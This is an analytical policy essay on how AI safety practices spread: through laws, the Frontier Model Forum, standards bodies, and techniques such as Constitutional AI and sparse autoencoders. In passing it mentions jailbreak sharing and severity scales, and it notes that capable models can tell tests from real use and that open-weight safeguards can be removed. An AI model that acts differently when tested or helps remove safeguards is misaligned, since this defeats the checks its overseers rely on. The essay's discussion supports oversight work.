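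Whatever influence Anthropic had did not depend on being the leader. It was never in first place on Epoch AI's index during 2025, the year it endorsed SB 53. It did need to be a credible developer of advanced models, but a lab six months behind the leader would also have been credible. Anthropic was roughly six months or more behind in 2023, when it published the policy that legislators later treated as evidence of best practice.

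Europe is a harder case for the argument, because the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 although no company at the frontier was based there. The people who drafted the Act's code of practice could still draw on a dozen frameworks that labs had already published. But the EU's power to make companies comply came from the size of its market.

Laws can also spread by imitation, as in New York. Governor Hochul brought the RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) says inspired the laws in both New York and Illinois. Copying California's law also lowered some of New York's standards. Between the original act and the final version, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

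### Delay, borders and minimum duties

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's first policy within eight months, but SB 53 took effect 27 months after it and the RAISE Act will take effect after 39. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Because laws take this long, a lab's example can matter more. In the hypothetical calculation of what leading is worth, a law that arrived after 12 months halved the benefit of leading. A law that arrived after 27 months would not reduce the benefit, because rivals would already have copied the practice from either lab.

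A law also applies only within its jurisdiction. The RAISE Act covers models that operate in New York, wherever a company trained them, but state officials would struggle to enforce it against a Chinese developer with no American business. People in New York could still download that developer's open-weight models.

Congress could override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. OpenAI has proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring states from setting their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would also override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because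 it would override state laws so broadly.

Companies may also do no more than the law requires. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than choosing a safety plan and being honest about it. A company can change its plan at any time if it publishes its reasons. The largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to need a framework.

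Because the law fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to promise less. For example, a company can keep an ambitious policy voluntary and write a more modest one for the regulator. Calvin accuses Anthropic of something close to this, saying that its compliance framework is weaker than its scaling policy and contains no binding rules on using models inside the company. SB 53 permits that omission, since a developer has to describe how it manages the risks of internal use but doesn't have to accept any particular limit. Amodei defends the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

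In its letter to the California legislature, Anthropic argued the opposite, that a legal minimum keeps voluntary standards from falling. Without SB 53, the company warned, competition might push labs to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. This supports having a law, but it is in tension with the idea of a race to the top, because it implies that competition can undo good practices as well as spread them. SB 53 protects only some of those practices. When Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in February 2026, the law had been in force for less than two months, and it did not require the company to keep its earlier promise to pause.

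## The Frontier Model Forum and formal standards bodies

AI companies can also write shared rules through an industry association or the organisations that publish technical standards. If this spreads safety practices well, a careful lab could influence its competitors by serving on a committee, even without having the best model.

### Who can join the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its scaling policy. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), they wanted it to promote safety research and work out best practices, and they invited other companies to join. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director listed the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris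 Meserole*, 2026).

Member companies fund the Forum through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it. The Forum has a policy against lobbying. A company that wants to join must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, a member must also publicly acknowledge the risks, disclose how it evaluates them, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, support safety research (including outside evaluations), and commit money and staff time for at least three years.

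The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be almost a year behind the leader and still qualify. Anthropic would have met this test in early February 2025, when it trailed OpenAI by about seven months. Wanting a seat in the Forum gives a lab a reason to stay within a year of the frontier, but not to compete for first place.

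### What the Forum has changed

The Forum's most distinctive work is a system for exchanging sensitive information. All its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum received its mandate to set up such a system. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says experts and lawyers from the companies had spent the previous year deciding what the agreement should cover. It covers flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could do large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. An outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), calls the agreement narrowly scoped.

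In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Forum wrote that this had supported the companies' efforts to make their models safer, but did not say how many items they had shared or name any safeguard they had changed. It had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for questions about biology and hacking that could have a harmless or dangerous purpose.

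Sharing jailbreaks is probably the part of the Forum's work most likely to have changed what companies do, since an engineer who receives a working jailbreak can test it the same day. The sender's rank among AI labs matters little, because any member can discover a jailbreak and the recipients can check for themselves whether it works on their models.

Members also share information when they have a commercial reason to. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. Meserole told Congress that this copying, known as distillation, transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a safety concern, but the companies would have wanted to stop competitors from copying their products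 anyway.

The law limits how much competitors can tell each other. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on which security information companies can share without breaking antitrust or export rules. In an issue brief the month before, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) had also called for stronger protections for those who share information. The brief described informal briefings in which a developer would tell officials about a new capability. A Forum document on a US government website distinguishes such exchanges from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority within a set period after something has gone wrong.

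There is less evidence that the Forum spread safety frameworks. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) notes that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. But three of the six members, including the founding member Microsoft, published theirs only in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, as did three companies outside the Forum. The report itself describes the frameworks' main components as in line with the Seoul commitments.

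The Forum may have improved its members' safety frameworks. It published a guide to the components of a framework in November 2024, three months before the deadline. In the SaferAI researchers' assessment of twelve frameworks, the six members averaged 24% and the six other companies 14%. About half of the difference comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which wrote their first frameworks before the guide existed. The other four members averaged 19% and were also much larger companies than the non-members Magic, Naver and Cohere.

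The Frontier Model Forum's reports mostly compare existing practice and identify unsolved problems. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), for example, describes the choice of baseline for judging a model's risk as an open question that common industry practice might help answer. These reports are public, so they are useful to anyone writing a policy, including people at companies outside the Forum, but they don't commit members to anything.

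In November 2026, the Forum proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which is a stronger candidate for a practice that spread through the Forum. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use.

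Anthropic had already published an early draft of a similar scale when it restored Fable 5 after the shutdown in June. It had been working on the draft with partners in Glasswing, its programme that gives security specialists access to Mythos. Anthropic had a pressing reason to want an agreed scale, because it believed the government had forced the shutdown over a minor jailbreak. The Forum may have built on Anthropic's draft, though the similarity alone doesn't establish that. If it did, a lab with one of the two best public models started a practice and an industry body took it up within months, as Amodei would predict. The scale is still only a proposal for rating a problem.

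Forum members have differed in how they handle jailbreak reports. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way for outsiders to report a jailbreak. Even FAR.AI, Gleave's own well-connected testing organisation, found that labs disputed how serious its findings were and did not guarantee that they would act on them. So the two developers with the strongest models had adopted an easy practice, and the other four Forum members had not copied it, although their staff regularly met staff from those two.

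### Whether a small membership helps

Limiting membership to a few developers makes some of this work possible. A list of working jailbreaks would help an attacker, so each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. An agreement is also easier to write for six companies than for sixty.

But the Forum leaves out some of the companies whose conduct matters most. xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer are outside it. The reasons are probably the Forum's other membership conditions, politics and the companies' own preferences. Weak models can't explain most of the absences, because the best open-weight models would easily pass the Forum's 12-month test. Applicants must already have adopted basic practices, including a review process that can stop a release, so the Forum has little to offer companies that refuse to adopt them.

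Comparisons between Forum members and other companies are hard to interpret because the Forum admits only companies that meet its entry conditions. Members had kept more of their White House commitments than other signatories, for instance, but they would probably have done so without joining.

In its February update, the Forum announced plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing this information would help companies deal with jailbreaks and threats, which they can act on out of self-interest. It seems less likely to persuade a reluctant company to delay a model.

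### How committees write a standard

Formal standards bodies are open to many more participants than the Frontier Model Forum. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee of national standards bodies, each with one vote. When a national body proposes a standard and enough others support it, a working group of experts, many of them company employees, drafts the text and revises it until the committee broadly agrees. The national bodies then vote on a near-final draft, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process typically takes about three years.

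A developer's rank on a capability index has no formal weight in standards bodies. Developers gain influence by sending knowledgeable people to meetings for years, which a company with a mediocre model can do as easily as the leader. But a standard can take three years to develop, which is very slow for a field where leads last weeks.

The best-known AI standard so far is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it does so and check again in later years. The standard does not name any ability that would make a model too dangerous to release, and a company could meet it without testing for biological-weapons risk. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification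 in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Amazon's own models were much weaker than Anthropic's at the time, so companies evidently did not need a leading lab to adopt this practice first.

In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the AI Act. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, but the committee missed the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 the two organisations shortened their procedures to try to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood, because it covers how well an organisation runs its own processes, whereas the Act is meant to protect the public's health, safety and rights.

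These European standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on its code of practice, which took less than ten months to draft. The drafters didn't need the agreement of dozens of national bodies, and the labs' existing frameworks probably saved them time.

The American equivalent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a government agency that can publish guidance without an international vote. It released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, 18 months after first asking for public comments and eight months before Anthropic's first policy. The framework gives general advice on governing and measuring risk but sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to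 the American AI safety institute, which tests models with their developers' agreement.

### Why companies follow voluntary standards

Most standards are voluntary, but customers' contracts often require companies to follow them. A bank or hospital that can't inspect a supplier's AI system can demand a certificate of compliance instead, and a supplier without one loses the sale. This works well for security and data handling, where a failure would hurt the customer. Customers have much less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon.

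Insurers can have a similar effect by charging more or refusing cover when a company ignores a standard. But they need to estimate the risk, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

A law can make a standard nearly compulsory without requiring it. Under the AI Act, once the Commission has formally recognised a European standard, regulators assume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. California's SB 53 applies weaker pressure. It requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks, but does not specify which ones they must follow.

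A lab could therefore influence its competitors by getting its methods into a standard that the law later recognises. That influence would then no longer depend on what competitors thought of the lab's models.

### Two plans from September 2026

On 21 September 2026, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, working through CAISI, national industry bodies and AI safety institutes around the world. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the proposed subjects: how to measure the share of AI research that a company has automated, when an automated process should trigger a human review, and how to classify and report incidents. An OpenAI official said the company wanted the incident rules to cover testing as well as the real world, according to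 *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face, which California's reporting rules had missed, happened during testing.

OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. They would therefore be binding only where customers, insurers or national laws required them. On 30 November, the company published a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

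Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the body would turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards, support outside testing before release, and decide who is qualified to audit a lab.

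The same report traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led standards body on 14 July. Google's best model ranked behind both Anthropic's and OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index that summer, but within about two months those two leading developers were working on Hassabis's proposal. They had other reasons to do so, since the Hugging Face incident became public that July. The White House had also told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

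Hassabis's model was FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. By law, brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and that nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. 李 adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the government's plan. The new body is not expected to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models at first, and some in the industry worry that it could become a barrier to such competitors.

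### Nuclear power: peer review with a regulator behind it

Two older American industries have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company running a commercial reactor in the country joined.

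INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies. The team watches how people work, compares it with the best practice they know of, and grades the plant. INPO shares the grades with the companies' chief executives at an annual meeting, but not with the public. The industry's mutual insurer also considers them when setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. Stricter government rules and better equipment contributed, so not all of that improvement was due to INPO.

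Peer pressure did not always work. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, which INPO criticised for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and its top executives left. INPO had found the problem first, but its criticism had little effect until the government order gave it force.

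INPO's standards did not come from a single dominant company. Its first president was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and its inspectors spread good methods from any plant to all the others. This gives some support to the view that safety practices can spread without a leading lab.

AI companies share one of the nuclear industry's motives for cooperating on safety. Rees's title refers to the risk that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and a catastrophe caused by one company's model could do the same to AI developers. But most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching each other how to run a reactor, whereas AI companies would be helping direct competitors. INPO could also learn from frequent minor faults, while AI labs have no agreed everyday measure of how close they have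 come to a catastrophe.

### Chemicals: self-regulation without penalties

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster, the December 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and other matters. In its first decade, the programme did not require outside checks on compliance, and the association did not expel anyone for failing to comply.

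King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. This let them test whether members were improving relative to similar companies, so they would not credit the programme with an industry-wide decline.

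Members improved no faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that members improved more slowly. They also found that companies with higher emissions for their sector were more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's good reputation than for its discipline.

A comparison like this can't fully separate the effect of joining from differences between members and non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to correct for those differences and reached a similar result, finding that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution than comparable plants. In a separate study, however, they found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 70%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions.

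If that explanation is right, it suggests that an industry body can more easily spread AI practices without penalties when those practices benefit the companies themselves. Companies already want to stop thieves from stealing model weights and competitors from copying their models, and the Forum's members do cooperate to prevent copying. Delaying a profitable model, or adding a strict safeguard that annoys biologists, costs the company money and mostly protects other people.

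The comparison with chemicals is imperfect because a small chemical producer could break its promises unnoticed, whereas there are only about a dozen important AI developers, and groups such as The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute watch them closely. That scrutiny gives companies more reason to publish what they promised, but outsiders can't measure a lab's internal testing or security as easily as the government can collect figures on a factory's emissions.

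The table compares the bodies on the points where the nuclear and chemical programmes differed most.

| Body | Who takes part | Who checks | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US operator of a commercial reactor | Teams that include staff from other companies | Insurance premiums and a federal regulator that can close a plant |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Members of the trade association | The companies themselves | Expulsion, in theory |
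| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies that meet its entry conditions | No published checks on members' conduct | No published penalties |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Outside testers and auditors | Not yet decided |

The planned authority would improve on the Forum if independent auditors really inspected its members. It would still lack universal membership and a regulator, the two things that helped INPO most. Congress may create the regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would establish one in the Commerce Department, with the power to block dangerous models. Under the strictest of them, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, much as a nuclear operator needs a licence. Unless one of these bills passes, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can invite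 Meta or xAI to meet their standards but cannot force them to.

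## Safety practices that began behind the frontier or outside the labs

Some safety practices have spread because someone published an idea that other developers found useful, with no summit, law or committee involved. If the originator had weak models or none, the quality of its models can't explain why others adopted the practice.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document, published with an AI model, that explains what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted to let customers and regulators compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, so they asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists nine sections in the proposed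 format, including training data, test data and ethical considerations. Mitchell's two sample cards described a program that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

Model cards came from Google, which was among the strongest AI developers in 2018, but there is little sign that its strength helped the idea spread. The sample cards described ordinary classifiers, and anyone can write a card for any model. OpenAI published one for GPT-2 about a year later. In 2021, Mitchell moved to Hugging Face, where developers share open models and each model's page has space for a card.

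Developers also have a selfish reason to write model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that adding detailed cards to poorly documented models moderately increased downloads. Free tools make the cards quick to write. But developers filled in the section on training far more often than the sections on limitations and evaluation, which matter more for safety.

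As labs built filters and other software around their models, some model cards grew into system cards, which can run to more than a hundred pages. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, reported what outside experts found when they tested whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI had the best public model at the time, and its competitors later published similar results for their own models. The general format came from researchers writing about a smile detector, but OpenAI did much to turn it into a report on severe risks. OpenAI's role fits Amodei's claim better than the rest of this history does.

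Longer documents have not always meant more disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they reveal about their models. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the average score fell from 58 to 40, and major developers now disclose less about their training data and model size. The index also changed its questions and added companies between those editions, so the actual decline in disclosure is smaller than the drop in scores.

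### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three months before Anthropic first sold a model. Companies usually trained their chatbots to be harmless with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic had a model, rather than people, judge responses for harmfulness using a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

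The method has two stages. First, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic uses those choices as the training signal for reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful, but no longer which were harmful.

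Anthropic gave four reasons for developing the method. It wanted to learn how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and to make the rules governing a model easier to see. It also wanted a model that explained its objections instead of dodging questions, and to avoid collecting new human judgements each time it changed the rules. The last two reasons would appeal even to a company with no interest in safety.

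Three months earlier, DeepMind had described a chatbot called Sparrow, which it trained partly on people's judgements of whether an answer broke a written rule. Anthropic's main contribution was to have a model make these judgements.

Google was an early follower. In September 2023 its researchers reported that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback on a summarising task. Google's December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes a way of producing safety training data that was loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, with versions of Google's content policy as the constitution. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model also credits Constitutional AI. These acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than anything in the safety frameworks, because both companies named the method they drew on.

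OpenAI is a less certain case. Its "deliberative alignment" method, also from December 2024, trains a model to reason about the text of OpenAI's safety rules and uses another model to judge the results. The method resembles Anthropic's approach, but OpenAI could have developed it from its own earlier work.

By the time Google described its version, Anthropic's models were second only to OpenAI's. But Anthropic had published the paper before it had a product on the market, so customers and rivals could not yet rank its models. It did have a reputation, because several of its founders had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that alone would have led researchers elsewhere to read its papers.

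DeepSeek's use of the method also shows that a safety technique can spread without its original purpose. DeepSeek had V3 vote on the quality of its own answers to questions with no checkable solution, which mainly makes a model more useful. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute panel still gave the company a failing grade for safety.

### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers wanted to interpret those numbers as concepts, but believed that single neurons often responded to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network designed to separate the concepts.

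It takes the list of numbers from one layer, *h*, and converts it into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from *z*. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding *h*. The second grows as more entries of *z* move away from zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Because the network can use only a few entries at a time, each one tends to stand for something specific, such as a language or a place. Researchers learn what an entry means by looking at the text that activates it most, or by changing its value and seeing how the model's output changes.

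The tool is older than large language models. *Position* (2025) traces it to work on images from 2011 and 2014. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs Smith and three colleagues, none of whom worked at a frontier lab, applied it to small open language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Applying the tool took orders of magnitude less computing power than training the models. To check whether the entries made sense, they used an automated scoring method that OpenAI had published that May, so they also benefited from a leading lab's research.

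Anthropic published similar results the following month, from a language model with a single layer. It was already selling Claude 2, but the experiment did not need a model that advanced. Google DeepMind published an improved version of the tool in April 2024. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in May, and in June OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4. OpenAI had the most capable public model that month, so within nine months the leading lab had adopted a method from outside researchers and a lab behind it. This refutes the claim that only the leading lab can spread safety practices, at least for research methods.

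Enthusiasm has since cooled. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simpler tools had done better at detecting harmful requests. The subtitle of *Position* recommends using them "to discover unknowns", a narrower job than monitoring a model for known dangers. Researchers were still building on the method in 2026. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* proposes a new way to interpret the entries, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* calls the method scalable. But Cunningham and colleagues had hoped for a step towards a complete list of a model's concepts, which could guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. Nobody has come close to such a list. Labs took up the method quickly, before anyone knew how much safety it would provide.

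### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Concordia AI builds no frontier models, and the laboratory's models were not among the world's best. The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning of them. A model that crosses neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with ordinary precautions. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and one in the red zone may need restrictions on its development or release.

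The laboratory also used the framework to test recent models for seven kinds of risk, with Concordia AI running the biological and chemical tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the models crossed a red line. The 2026 edition added 17 harder hacking scenarios and a system for patching software flaws automatically.

For the first year, Chinese developers showed little sign of following. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, with evidence up to early June, still listed no published framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. In December 2024, before the Shanghai framework existed, 17 Chinese companies had signed commitments that closely mirrored the Seoul text, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, but DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed them in 2025. Asia Society's *Reporting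 Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as legal compliance, and that regulators care mostly about information security and the content of models' answers.

Z.ai was the first major developer to publicly take up the framework, 16 months after it appeared. Its staff worked with Concordia AI on a companion document for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adopts the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, published that July, and adapts the rest of that framework. A company that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use it, fix it remotely or take it back. The document therefore recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after removing its safeguards, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability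 than a model the developer keeps on its own servers. For models in the yellow zone, it recommends releasing the weights in stages or only to vetted users.

These recommendations are for developers in general and don't bind Z.ai, but its conduct had already changed a little. On 14 August 2026, the company said that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tried the model first. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

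The second version of the Shanghai framework had come out the month before and may have influenced the delay. But Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos in April, and Z.ai was comparing its model with Anthropic's, so the American example may have mattered at least as much.

Chinese companies had ignored Anthropic and OpenAI, which have stronger models, for even longer, as their frameworks had been public since 2023. The slow response to the Shanghai laboratory therefore doesn't show that companies ignored it because its models were weak. The laboratory may spread its practices faster through regulation. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new group on AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and called at the group's first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

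### Cheap practices and costly ones

The table sets out who followed each practice, how soon, and what they stood to gain.

| Practice | Originator's position | Followers | Delay | Benefit to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards (2018) | Researchers at a leading company, writing about simple models | OpenAI, then most large developers | About 1 year for OpenAI | More downloads, clearer documentation |
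| Constitutional AI (2022) | A lab with no model on sale | Google, DeepSeek | 1 to 2 years | Less need for human judgements |
| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Outside researchers, and a near-frontier lab using a tiny model | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 7 to 9 months | A new way to study its own models |
| Shanghai framework (2025) | A state-backed institute and a consultancy | Z.ai, in part | 16 months | Mostly reputation |

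Model cards, Constitutional AI and sparse autoencoders were all published in enough detail for others to copy. Copying them took few resources, and a developer could want them for its own reasons. A company will adopt a practice if the benefit to itself, plus any outside pressure, outweighs the effort and expense. When the benefit alone is enough, it hardly matters who thought of the practice or how good their models were.

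The Shanghai framework is more demanding. A developer that took it seriously might have to suspend the release of a finished model, and would gain little except a better reputation. The same is true of the promise to stop training, which each company weakened as it copied Anthropic's first policy. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But none promised to go first, and all three made their support depend on other well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, agreeing to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

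Restrictions that cost revenue have fared no better. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed course by 2026. These frontier companies copied each other's reversal more readily than they had copied the ban. Anthropic later gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

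Someone who wants Anthropic to stay at the frontier could argue that its rank matters most for these demanding practices. Easy ones spread anyway, so a leader's influence would show only in practices that competitors wouldn't otherwise adopt. This objection is reasonable, and it limits how strongly the history of model cards or sparse autoencoders counts as evidence against Amodei's gradient version. But a leader that holds back gives its competitors a chance to overtake it, which is a reason for them not to hold back too. Even a two-week delay like Z.ai's would use up more than a quarter of the seven weeks that a model typically holds first place.

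### Whether safety research needs a frontier model

A second argument for staying at the frontier is that safety techniques may work on weak models but fail on strong ones. A lab without a strong model could therefore spend years on techniques that turn out to be useless.

Tse and colleagues give several examples. "Unlearning" is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but a model that is good at learning from its prompt can regain that knowledge when a user supplies it. The gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so an experiment on a small model will understate the danger from larger ones. The most capable models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests designed for weaker models less reliable.

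Sparse autoencoders partly support this argument. Researchers with small models showed that the method was promising, but it took Anthropic and OpenAI to show that it could be applied to models people were using. On the other hand, the method later disappointed when researchers compared it with simpler tools, and that comparison doesn't require the world's best model.

Researchers outside the leading labs can also study strong models. Some work on a model's internal activity needs its weights, and open-weight releases provide them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes that build no frontier models, assessed the model's hacking ability. According to Lawfare, the evaluation found it roughly level with American frontier models from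 about six months earlier. Publishing the weights would let anyone with enough computing power examine a model that would have been among the best in the world at the start of the year.

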